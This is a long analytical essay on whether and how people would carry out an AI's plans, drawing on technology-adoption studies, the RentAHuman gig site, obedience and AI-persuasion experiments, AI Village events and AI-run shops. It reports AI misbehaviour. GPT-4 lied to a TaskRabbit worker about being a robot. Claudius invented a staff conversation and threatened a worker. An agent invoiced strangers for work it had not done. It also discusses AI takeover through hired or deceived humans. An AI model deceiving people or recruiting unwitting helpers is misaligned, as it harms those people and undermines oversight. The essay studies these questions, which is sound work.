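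A technology can arrive in a country without many people using it. A country can have had piped water for a century and still have cities where most households lack it. Research discussed on Marginal Revolution found that the delay before poor countries adopted new technologies had moved closer to that of rich countries, while the gap in how intensively they used them had widened. *How do new technologies diffuse?* estimates that developing economies use new technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

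These averages don't show why any particular country was late. A lag of 45 years may include ignorance, poverty, a ban and a sensible decision to wait, so the figure doesn't show how much better advice would have shortened it. Delay is also common among firms with plenty of money and information. Atkin and colleagues cite a 1961 study by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that half of the major American iron and steel firms took more than ten years to adopt certain coke ovens and annealing lines that all the firms eventually used.

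### Better offers and real conflicts

In several Sialkot firms, a payment of $150 ended the resistance. The new die saved the owner far more than the cutter stood to lose, so a deal could have left both better off, but nobody had proposed one. Some of the people in Fukuyama's city may be in a similar position. The authority could guarantee the water workers' jobs or pensions, and crews could dig up one short stretch of road at a time. Households that now buy from the water mafias might pay less overall for piped water, even at the higher official price. A superintelligent adviser would probably be good at finding such deals, and Fukuyama goes too far when he says that it would have no way of overcoming these problems.

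There may be no such deal for other opponents. The water mafia makes its money by overcharging residents, so any system that works well destroys its business. The city could try to buy it out, but its armed men could come back and ask for more. The finance minister may fully understand the plan and still prefer to spend the money on hospitals, and better information might not settle that disagreement about priorities. Opponents could also ask their own AI how to defend their position.

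Even a deal that benefits everyone needs someone to fund it, and people have to believe they will be paid. In Sialkot, the researchers funded the bonuses and paid a third of each upfront. Five of the 15 owners still declined. One left the choice to his cutter, who said the bonus was "not worth all the tensions in future" because he did not expect the owner to compensate him for the extra panels. An AI could design a similar offer, but it would need access to money and a way to make its promises credible.

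Sometimes opposition ends because the opponents' own circumstances change. By 1856 the engineer Joseph Bazalgette had drawn up plans for a new sewer system in London, but officials spent the next two years arguing about the cost and where the sewage should go. In the hot summer of 1858 the smell of the Thames became unbearable inside the Houses of Parliament, and within weeks members passed a law that let the work go ahead, though the plans were much the same as before.

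### Whether the unused ideas were good

All this holds only if the neglected ideas were worth using. Outsiders who recommend an idea do not have to live with the result, and the people who ignore it may know of drawbacks the outsiders missed. If so, some apparent failures to use intelligence are well-informed decisions.

The football study partly supports this objection. Before the researchers designed their die, they offered a local consultant $4,125 to find a way to reduce costs. He spent several days in Sialkot and could not improve on the existing method, as one would expect if people in the trade had already found the obvious improvements. The researchers' first design cut four pentagons at a time, which made it heavy and awkward to handle, and all 19 firms that accepted an offer to exchange it chose a version that cut two. A tenth of firms had little reason to adopt either version,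 since they would have saved $37 a month or less. Customers also sometimes insisted on the same dies as in their previous orders.

However, one of the largest firms in Sialkot, which had not received a free die, bought 40 of them and eventually used them for all its production. It probably would not have done so if the die were unprofitable. Unusually, this firm paid its workers a monthly salary with a performance bonus, so the slower die did not reduce their pay as it would have under a piece rate. In the Indian experiment, too, the benefits appeared in the plants' output, so the evidence for them did not rest only on the consultants' opinion.

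The objection is more convincing for the long historical lags. Many factory owners were right to keep their steam-driven plants for a while. The 45-year average is measured from the date of invention, when a technology is often expensive and unreliable, and a country that waits for a better version may lose little. The two experiments are better evidence that people neglect good ideas, because the researchers could measure the benefits. But the researchers had picked methods they expected to work, so their results cannot show what proportion of unused ideas are good.

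If people reject many ideas because the ideas are bad, an AI with better ideas should see more of them used, but only if people can tell that they are better. The Sialkot owners had the researchers' word and a demonstration in their own workshops, yet many of them relied on their cutters, whom they had employed for years. A child-labour scandal in the 1990s had left owners in the city suspicious of anyone who came asking questions, and at first about a third of the firms would not answer the researchers' survey. A cleverer adviser would have faced the same suspicion, though it might have thought earlier of asking a cutter to use the die while the owner watched.

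## Whether people help an AI that asks

In Sialkot, the offer of a month's pay persuaded some cutters to show their employers that a new die worked. The researchers who made the offer could visit the workshop, hand over part of the money and answer questions about who they were. An AI would usually have to make its offer through a screen, and some people may not want to work for a machine.

People might help an AI because:

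- it pays them;
- their employer tells them to follow its instructions;
- it persuades them that what it wants is worth doing;
- they are attached to it;
- they do not know that an AI is involved.

People can be paid to help an AI without knowing they are helping one. A courier, for example, may never learn that an AI booked the delivery. To help knowingly, a person has to know both that an AI is asking and what the help is for, and they can easily know one without the other.

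### Pay

In February 2026 two software developers, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for jobs that need a body. People list their skills and hourly rates. An agent can search the list, post a job and put the payment in escrow, where the site holds it until the work is done. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that one of the first jobs paid $100 for standing in a crowded place with a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign", and describes the site as probably a gimmick.

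Many people signed up to do jobs for AI agents on RentAHuman. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports 130 applicants by the first morning, 1,000 by the next day and another 145,000 a day later. Soon afterwards, the site showed more than 160,000 people but only 81 AI agents posting jobs, according to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*. By December 2026, RentAHuman claimed more than 787,000 profiles on its home page, *Hire humans for any task*.

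Creating a profile is free, so these numbers are weak evidence of who would turn up for work. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 of the site's public job listings on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings paid less than $10. The status of the listings was as follows:

| Status | Listings |
|---|---|
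| Open | 168 |
| Cancelled | 50 |
| Assigned to a worker | 39 |
| Completed | 37 |
| Partially filled | 9 |

The 303 listings offered 12,049 places for workers, since one listing can offer hundreds, for instance to people who will each follow the same social media account. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 of the listings were filled or partly filled, but the 295 must be places, because 168 listings were still open, 50 had been cancelled, and 194 of the 295 came from just nine listings. On that reading, hirers had filled about 2.4% of the places. The table of fill rates in the same paper gives 0.8%.

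The number of applications is also uncertain. Mehta and Deshkumar give a total of 50,953, but their breakdown by type of hirer adds up to 29,953. Either way, people sent between 100 and 170 applications for every place that a hirer filled.

Even the 37 completed listings may not all be finished jobs, because 35 of them showed no place filled. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that hirers were getting work without paying for it. One of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, sent a screenshot as proof, and was neither accepted nor paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter's similar experience. These are only two people's experiences, though, and hirers may have closed many of the other listings because they lost interest or settled with a worker elsewhere.

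On this evidence, there were far more willing workers than jobs. By then 539,000 people had registered, about 1,800 for each listing and about 45 for each place. It is less clear why there were so few jobs. Most AI agents can spend only what their owners allow, and an owner who needs a parcel collected can already call a courier. Hirers may also have looked through the applicants and found nobody suitable, which the public data would not show.

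The market still looked small in the spring. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) searched RentAHuman and a rival site, Human Pages, on 31 May and found 981 listings. Hirers had cancelled 531 of them, and only one of the 981 was on Human Pages. A third site had no jobs in May and four in August. YeckehZaare could see the listings but not whether anyone did the work or was paid.

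The company itself reports more success. It claims 500,000 users and $20,000 of monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch, according to the founder's profile on *RentAHuman*, a page on the website of Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backs it. That is four cents a month per user, and the company does not explain on the page what anyone was paying for. It also mentions a trial in which an AI manages a laundromat, but gives no results.

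### Who was hiring

Mehta and Deshkumar could tell how each listing had reached the site. At least 99 of the 303 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, meaning that a program submitted them directly instead of a person using the website's form. Some of the posting was plainly automatic. One account put up 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart.

The 32.7% is a minimum for automated posting, because a bot that operates the website through a browser looks just like a person. The share posted by AI systems that decided for themselves to hire somebody could be much lower, because a person can write a short script that posts the same advertisement 20 times, or tell an AI assistant exactly what to advertise.

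Workers had even less information about who was hiring them. The site's label described the hirer as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from programmatic channels. At the end of May, 72 of the 779 listings that YeckehZaare judged to advertise a real task carried a label naming an agent or bot, and those 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Hirers or the site supply these labels and nobody checks them, so comparing the two studies doesn't show that AI hiring fell from a third of the market to a tenth.

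RentAHuman shows that many people will apply for small jobs on a site that advertises work for AI. People who strongly objected to such work presumably stayed away. The site does not show whether applicants would prefer a human hirer at the same wage, since they could not tell whether a human or an AI was hiring them.

Many applicants also seem to have accepted some intrusion. Almost a third of the listings YeckehZaare studied required proof of identity, and nearly half required work in the physical world. Listings that demanded more received slightly fewer applications, but the difference disappeared once YeckehZaare accounted for how long each listing had been public.

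### Orders

Drivers for delivery and ride-hailing companies take instructions all day from software that offers them jobs, suggests routes and often sets fares. They follow it because a company pays them and has a recognised right to direct their work. By Hume's argument, an AI with no authority of its own might rely on a company's authority in this way. A warehouse worker would probably respond in much the same way to an AI that their employer had put in charge of the shift.

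*Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) tested in a laboratory whether people would obey a robot giving orders in person. The researchers asked people to keep renaming computer files by hand, a very dull task, after they had indicated that they wanted to stop. A 27-year-old man in a lab coat supervised half of the participants, and a knee-high robot with a high-pitched voice supervised the others. According to Vice's *A robot made me do it*, 86% of the man's participants kept working, compared with 46% of the robot's.

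The participants who obeyed the robot kept renaming files for 80 minutes. Some first tried to avoid the task or argued with the robot, then carried on, often reluctantly, according to a passage by Cormier and colleagues quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study suggests that you will obey your future robot boss*.

The robot was standing in for a researcher in a university study, and people who volunteer for a study expect to do what they are told, so some of its authority came from the university. On the other hand, a toy-sized robot from 2013 was less persuasive than a current AI model, which can answer whatever objection the participant raises. The percentages depend too much on that robot and that chore to predict much about an AI supervisor today. The study still shows that nearly half of the participants did something they disliked because a machine told them to, and that a man in a lab coat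 got considerably more obedience.

The experiment by Cormier and colleagues follows a tradition of obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram began in the early 1960s, though it asked people only to put up with boredom. In the best-known version of Milgram's study, about two thirds of the participants obeyed a researcher who told them to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks.

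### Persuasion

An AI with no authority and no money could still try to talk people into helping. The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with either an AI model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, to show how much ratings would change without persuasion.

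The human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a later round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still did better than every group.

| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
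|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. A debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable factual claims changed more minds, and the claims did not have to be accurate. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

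People who change their opinion of a policy may still not act on it, so the fourth experiment let participants give away real money. Each had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI model or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with participants who had chatted about something else, those who spoke to the canvassers gave about 7p more on average, and those who spoke to the AI gave about 21p more. Participants who spoke to the AI were also more likely to donate, and the ones who did gave more.

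The donation result is impressive as a comparison between persuaders, but it is weak evidence that people would work for an AI. The most participants could lose was a pound they had just been given. They made one decision, without leaving their seats, and the money went to a well-known children's charity. Someone who drove across town for an AI every week for three months would have to decide each week whether to continue, after talking to friends who might find it odd.

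The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the donors again about four and a half months later, they could not detect any effect on a new donation decision from either the AI or the canvassers. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Fading persuasion would be less of a problem for an AI than for a charity that pays canvassers by the hour, because the AI can write to the same person every morning for almost nothing. But the person has to keep reading, and in ordinary life the hard part may be getting them to open the second message. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants were paid to spend a quarter of an hour in conversation, and that platforms may block an AI from reaching people at all.

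### Advice to lie

Most people already approve of giving to children in need. An earlier experiment tested whether people would follow an AI's advice to do something they know is wrong. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*, gave 1,572 people a task in which they could earn more by lying. Some of them first read advice, written by either a language program or a person, that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty.

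Advice to lie made people lie more, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest. The AI's advice influenced people as much as human advice did. The published version, *Corrupted by algorithms* (2023), reports that telling participants where the advice came from did not change their behavior.

The experiment predates current chatbots, so the advice must have been crude by today's standards. That makes the result a little more striking, because even crude advice was enough to lead people astray. But the participants kept the extra money when they lied, so the advice may have given them an excuse for something they were already tempted to do. An AI that wanted help with a dishonest plan would get it more easily from people who stood to gain, and the experiment did not test anyone else.

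Leib and colleagues' participants knew an AI was talking to them, but this did not protect them. The result weakens the hope that people would be safe as long as they knew.

### Attachment

Some people have worked hard on behalf of an AI model without pay. OpenAI released the model GPT-4o in 2024, and many users grew fond of its warm and often flattering style. Some thought of it as a friend or a partner. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

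OpenAI announced in late January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all, and said that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Users signed petitions, posted under the slogan "keep4o" and filled the comments wherever the company's executives appeared. This time OpenAI did not give way, and it removed the model on 13 February.

This campaign went on for months, which makes it better evidence of sustained effort than a single donation. The people involved knew they were defending an AI, but they were mostly asking for something they wanted themselves, the return of a companion. What they did was also easy and legal, and there is no good reason to think they were carrying out a plan of GPT-4o's.

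ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% of them is several hundred thousand people. Although that is far too few to win an election, it would give an AI more than enough helpers if even a small fraction of them did what it asked. Nobody knows what fraction would. The campaign failed because the decision belonged to a company that could lose those customers without much harm.

### Two events in San Francisco

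Fewer people have received a direct request from an AI agent with no employer behind it and no pay. This has happened on a small scale in the AI Village, a project in which several AI agents work together on a long task, each with its own computer and email account. AI Digest, the group that runs the project, lets the public watch and talk to the agents. In 2025, four agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

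They partly succeeded. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, 23 people gathered in Dolores Park in San Francisco on 18 June, though its timeline of the project puts the number at about 25. The attendees listened to the story, voted on how it should continue and ate pizza.

People had to help at almost every stage. The agents had no money, but they sent eight emails to possible venues and began negotiating over one that turned out to cost $7,500. A visitor to their chat room offered to make phone calls for them, since they could not speak. Others coached them through the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. The agents also spent four days looking for a mailing list of 93 people that one of them had made up, while several humans told them it had never existed. The operators eventually asked them to choose a park instead of a venue, and arranged for someone to film the event.

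The agents also needed a host, so one of them advertised on Twitter for a volunteer. Larissa Schiavo, who works with a group that studies whether AI systems might be conscious, offered to do it. She writes in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she was mainly curious. She also thought it would be good to have a recorded example of a person helping an AI in earnest when little was at stake, and she was free that evening.

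After Schiavo volunteered, she saw that the agents had listed her in their notes as their "PRIMARY HOPE". She writes that the phrase filled her with dread and appealed to her vanity, although she tries hard not to think of AI systems as people and doubted that the flattery was intentional. Over the next day she emailed the agents three times to ask for instructions, not realising they were switched off. On the evening of the event, she brought her own satellite internet connection to the park.

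This help was generous, and it came from an unusual person. Most of those who came were people Schiavo already knew or others interested in AI safety. One said they had flown in from Texas. Such a curious crowd is easier to find in San Francisco than in a town where nobody works on AI.

The agents tried to reward Schiavo by ordering her a cheese pizza. They went from one delivery website to another, but couldn't pay because they had no credit card. The pizza that everybody ate came from a running club that was having a picnic nearby and had bought too much.

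A year later AI Digest repeated the experiment with newer models and removed several of these obstacles. It gave the agents a $1,000 budget and a week of help from Schiavo, who was now an assigned organiser. She rented a venue on the first day. More than 70 people signed up online and 15 came, according to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026). An AI model wrote that account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes.

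Money and a professional organiser made the work go much more smoothly, but did not bring a larger crowd. The novelty may have worn off, or people may have had other plans on a Saturday night. Signing up was also free, as it was to create a profile on RentAHuman, and free events often lose most of the people who sign up, whoever organises them.

The second event is also one of the few cases in which a person knowingly helped an AI and someone else had arranged the help. Schiavo knew she was working for AI agents and knew what they wanted. AI Digest had asked her to put the agents' aims above her own, but it had also told her she could push back or suggest alternatives, and she did.

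### Help from people who do not know

An AI often does not need to say that it is an AI. A shop that receives an order by email will normally fill it if the payment clears, and a plumber who gets a booking through a website does not ask who typed it. This kind of help is probably the easiest for an AI to get, because it does not require people to change how they behave.

An AI may lie if someone asks whether it is one. When researchers tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, it tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve one of the puzzles that keep bots out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The researchers were helping GPT-4 use the site, so it was not acting alone, but the worker did not know that.

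People on RentAHuman could expect that an AI might be hiring, but they usually didn't know what the job was for. Mehta and Deshkumar describe an automated system that posted seven jobs paying people to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send in the answer. Hardly anyone would object to making that call, but the caller could not find out why the answer was wanted, or whether other people were making other harmless calls as part of the same plan.

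An account called Clawdia offered an odder job. It asked someone to meet a particular man at the door of a place in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. This could have been a joke between friends or a way to check where the man was at that time, and the person bringing the drink would not have known which.

### Help with something costly or harmful

People also applied for jobs on RentAHuman that looked plainly dishonest. One listing offered $15 for creating new email and phone accounts for the hirer and received 87 applications. Another asked for help with one-time passcodes, which protect accounts from intruders, and received 79. A hirer who wanted someone to impersonate another person in job interviews posted a related job that received 72.

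Mehta and Deshkumar found that the email listing and the one about job interviews both came through the ordinary website, so the hirers were quite possibly human. Dishonest online work is also much older than AI agents. Their paper cites earlier research that found about 30% of the jobs on another site, Freelancer.com, involved abuses such as creating fake accounts. So some people will already consider shady work for small sums, and an AI could turn to them. It is less certain that they would go through with the work, since applying takes a minute and some applicants may not have read the listing closely.

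Nobody has measured how people respond when they know that an AI is asking, know what it is asking for, and would have to make a real sacrifice or hurt someone else to provide it. That experiment would be hard to run honestly, because a researcher could not let participants commit a serious crime, and participants who guessed that the crime was fake might agree to anything.

People might be more suspicious of a machine than of a human accomplice, or they might feel less guilty if a machine had made the plan, so the result is hard to predict. Pay would presumably matter, as it does with human employers. Some people already refuse quite harmless requests from AIs. In 2026, for example, a volunteer software maintainer turned down an AI agent's contribution.

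After the picnic, Schiavo offered to spend $100 of her own money on supplies for a second one and to buy whatever the agents listed. She did not expect them to ask for drugs or a dirty bomb, but she thought they might ask for whale milk and forget the napkins. In that case, she planned to leave out the milk and bring napkins anyway.

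## How well people carry out what an AI asks

Schiavo planned two changes to the agents' shopping list, and both would have improved the picnic. Other helpers depart from instructions in ways that leave the planner worse off. They may do half the job and report that they finished it, or try hard and get it wrong. The number of people willing to help an AI is therefore a poor guide to how much it would get done. RentAHuman's few completed listings don't settle this, because they don't show how well anybody worked.

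### Paying someone you cannot watch

Most football-factory owners in Sialkot did not know what the new die could do, even though they could walk over to the cutting table. This was a principal–agent problem, and an AI that hires strangers through a website has a severe form of it. The AI cannot visit the workplace, and most of what it knows about the work comes from the worker. If the worker sends a photograph of a clean room, it may show only one corner or a different room.

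Suppose a job costs a worker $20 of effort, meaning that $20 is the least the worker would accept for really doing it. The worker keeps the pay unless the AI catches them shirking, and cares only about the money. Call the pay w and the chance of catching a shirker p. Someone who does the job ends up with w − 20. Someone who shirks ends up, on average, with (1 − p)w. Doing the job is at least as good when

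w − 20 ≥ (1 − p)w, or pw ≥ 20

To get honest work on a $20 job, the pay times the chance of catching a shirker has to be at least $20. The AI has to offer about $22 if that chance is 90%, and $100 if it is 20%. The median RentAHuman listing paid $25, which in this model is enough only if the hirer would catch at least 80% of shirkers.

Cameras raise the chance of catching a worker who does the job badly. If a camera raised that chance from 20% to 80%, the pay needed to prevent bad work would fall from $100 to $25, so the camera would be worth up to $75 per job. But a camera over a shelf only shows whether a worker stocked it, not whether they were rude to a customer, and workers soon learn where it points.

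A reputation score raises the penalty for getting caught without changing p, the chance of getting caught. If a bad rating costs the worker R in lost earnings elsewhere, the condition becomes p(w + R) ≥ 20. With p at 20% and R at $60, the pay can fall to $40. This works only on people who can't simply open a new account and who want more jobs from hirers who read the score.

Repeat hiring has a similar effect and doesn't require help from other employers. Suppose the worker always expects nine more jobs on the same terms, and will lose them all if caught not doing the work. Each future job is worth w − 20 to someone who does the work, so the condition becomes p(w + 9(w − 20)) ≥ 20. At a 20% chance of getting caught, $28 a job is now enough. This doesn't require the AI to get better at catching people, but the worker has to believe that it will keep hiring.

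The AI has to pay more if it sometimes wrongly refuses to pay for good work. If it does this with probability q, the wage w must satisfy (p − q)w ≥ 20, where p is the chance that it catches a shirker. An AI that catches 90% of shirkers but also rejects 30% of honest workers has to pay about $33. If it can't tell good work from bad, p equals q and no wage will make people do the job properly.

All these sums are for a worker who feels no obligation to do what they agreed to do. Many people do a job because they said they would, so the sums are better read as what an AI would have to pay if it didn't want to rely on people keeping their word.

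### People who mislead their employer

Shirking is only part of what can go wrong. In *AI Can’t Beat Stupid*, a 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus objects to stories in which an AI without a body takes over the world by bribing, blackmailing and persuading people. The AI in these stories depends on others for every physical act, yet only the humans struggle. Elkus uses the military theorist Clausewitz's term "friction" for everything that makes a plan go worse in practice than on paper. He argues that other people are the greatest source of friction because they have their own interests and are hard to predict.

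His main example is Vladimir Putin's plan for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin prepared it largely alone and in secret. He needed his secret services to tell him how Ukrainians would respond and who would collaborate, but nobody had the power to contradict him. Informants told spies what they wanted to hear, the spies did the same for senior officers, and the officers did the same for Putin, who was too far from events to notice in time.

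People also learn to exploit the software that manages them. Ride-hailing apps raise fares when cars are scarce, and Elkus reports that Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to trigger these increases. He adds that much of the data an AI might use to understand people comes from fake users producing fake clicks. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American public health bodies had enormous resources for processing information and still could not get the public to wear masks.

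Elkus concedes that none of this "decisively" refutes the takeover stories. His two best examples support him less than they seem to, because they also show that a planner can get a lot done, including a lot of harm, through people who are misleading it. Putin's plan rested on false reports and failed in its main aims, but well over a hundred thousand soldiers still carried it out, with terrible results for Ukraine. The drivers who pushed up fares still drove the passengers.

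Human employers have the same problem, and some of them run organisations of more than a million people. They pick tasks whose results are easy to check, audit a sample of the rest, and promote people they have come to trust. This takes a lot of staff, and information still gets lost. If one supervisor can watch ten people, a thousand workers need a hundred supervisors, ten managers and a boss. Bad news from a worker then has to be passed up three times, and if that happens 80% of the time at each step, the boss hears only about half of it.

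A superintelligence might do better here than Putin did. If it ran as millions of copies, as Amodei expects, it could assign one to every worker, so nothing would get lost between layers of management. It could also check reports by asking several people who had never met about the same event. However, trials so far have involved only a few employees at a time.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

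In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, put a version of Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices, and Andon Labs staff did the physical work for an hourly fee.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers roughly the first month of a shop run by an AI called Claudius. The shop lost money, and the paper lists many failures, but none of them was bad restocking. The trouble came from the customers, Anthropic employees who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. They talked it into offering discount codes, and it gave away some items, ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. After one employee jokingly requested a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and Claudius sold them for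 less than it paid. When someone asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off even though they made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced an end to the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius also gave unreliable accounts of its dealings with its helpers, and an AI that misremembers what it arranged can't judge whether people did it. It invented a conversation about restocking with a woman called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no Sarah worked. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find someone else to do the restocking.

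Anthropic's follow-up *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a shop that was doing better. Claudius now ran on newer models, could see what each item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic credits the improvement more to the required checks than to the chief executive.

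Customers kept finding new ways to trick Claudius. It and its boss were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that American law has banned such deals since 1958. After an employee claimed, without evidence, to have a large block of votes in a poll to choose a name for the chief executive, Claudius announced that a member of staff had won the job itself. When someone reported shoplifting, it offered that person work as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. People had to step in each time. At the Wall Street Journal, where Anthropic installed another machine, reporters got the AI to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

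*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that humans could run the vending business much better. It also describes a test by about 25 Fortune journalists, who gave an Andon agent a forged letter on hotel notepaper. The agent wasn't fooled, but it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the event.

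The customers behaved much as Elkus would expect, although most of them were playing a game in which they had nothing to lose. Their behavior also mattered less over time, as newer models, better records and a few compulsory checks removed most of the losses within months. Human employers routinely use records and checks of this kind.

### AI managers with staff

Andon Labs then moved to businesses with employees. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. Luna had $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit. It hired the staff and could watch the shop through security cameras.

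One worker at a shop managed by Luna, an AI, arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). The cameras should have made this easy to catch, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In July, with Luna on a newer model, a worker opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

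Accounts differ on how lenient Luna was. The Next Web mentions months of warnings and extra training before the dismissal. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on the New York Times, reports that Luna responded to 27 late arrivals only with reassurance. Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close.

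In the pay example, then, getting caught has to include losing something as a result, and a camera alone doesn't ensure that. For months, workers at Andon Market had almost no chance of losing anything by coming in late. A worker who cared only about money would rarely have turned up. Yet Kaia Rivera, an employee, unlocks the shop each morning, fills the shelves and looks out for shoplifters. "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," she told the Times.

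Some of that diligence may be due to Andon Labs, which formally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and reads their messages to Luna. The staff know that people are behind the AI, and nobody knows how they would work for an AI without people behind it.

Good workers could not always make up for bad management. In June, two doctors tried to buy a pair of mugs while Luna was offline, but the employee on duty had no authority to take payment in any form. The doctors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken.

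Andon's café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona, has had similar problems. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff warned that they would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of the eggs and of the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed Mona's odder purchases to customers. *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that Mona also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver couldn't get in. One cause is that Mona forgets past orders once they fall outside the text the model can take in at one time, as an Andon employee explains in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026).

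Mona became a stricter supervisor after Andon switched it to a different model. It began checking supplies down to the box and asking why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. On the day Nextgov visited, there were no buns to sell because Mona had not ordered any.

The baristas could correct Mona because they knew the kitchen and knew what the eggs were for. An AI that hid its purpose, or split its plan into errands for strangers, would lose most of this help. For example, someone told only to call a library and ask for its opening hours can't point out that it is the wrong library.

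Neither business has made a profit. Andon Market took in about $20,000 in its first five months, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), while five months' rent comes to $37,500. Estimates of its total loss range from just under $40,000 to $62,000. The café had spent nearly 94% of its starting money, about $28,000, by June. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026) reports that it was still losing money in November, because Mona had stopped ordering fresh food to avoid waste and hungry customers were leaving. New shops often lose money under human managers too, and Andon has no human-run shop for comparison. Still, most of the known mistakes were the AI's, and the employees caught a fair number of them.

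Agents with no employees have not done better. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. One invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. The invoices were voided almost at once, so it is unknown whether anyone would have paid.

### Following instructions without the skill

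A person can want to do a job well and still be unable to. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether advice from AI makes up for a lack of practice. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a series of laboratory tasks without human guidance. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

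Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. Laziness is unlikely to explain the low completion rates, because participants earned an hourly wage with a bonus for finishing the study and attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions.

People who had the AI models and people who didn't both rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading, and that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Over the weeks, people with the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have been useful.

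So few people finished that the researchers could easily have missed a real benefit. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

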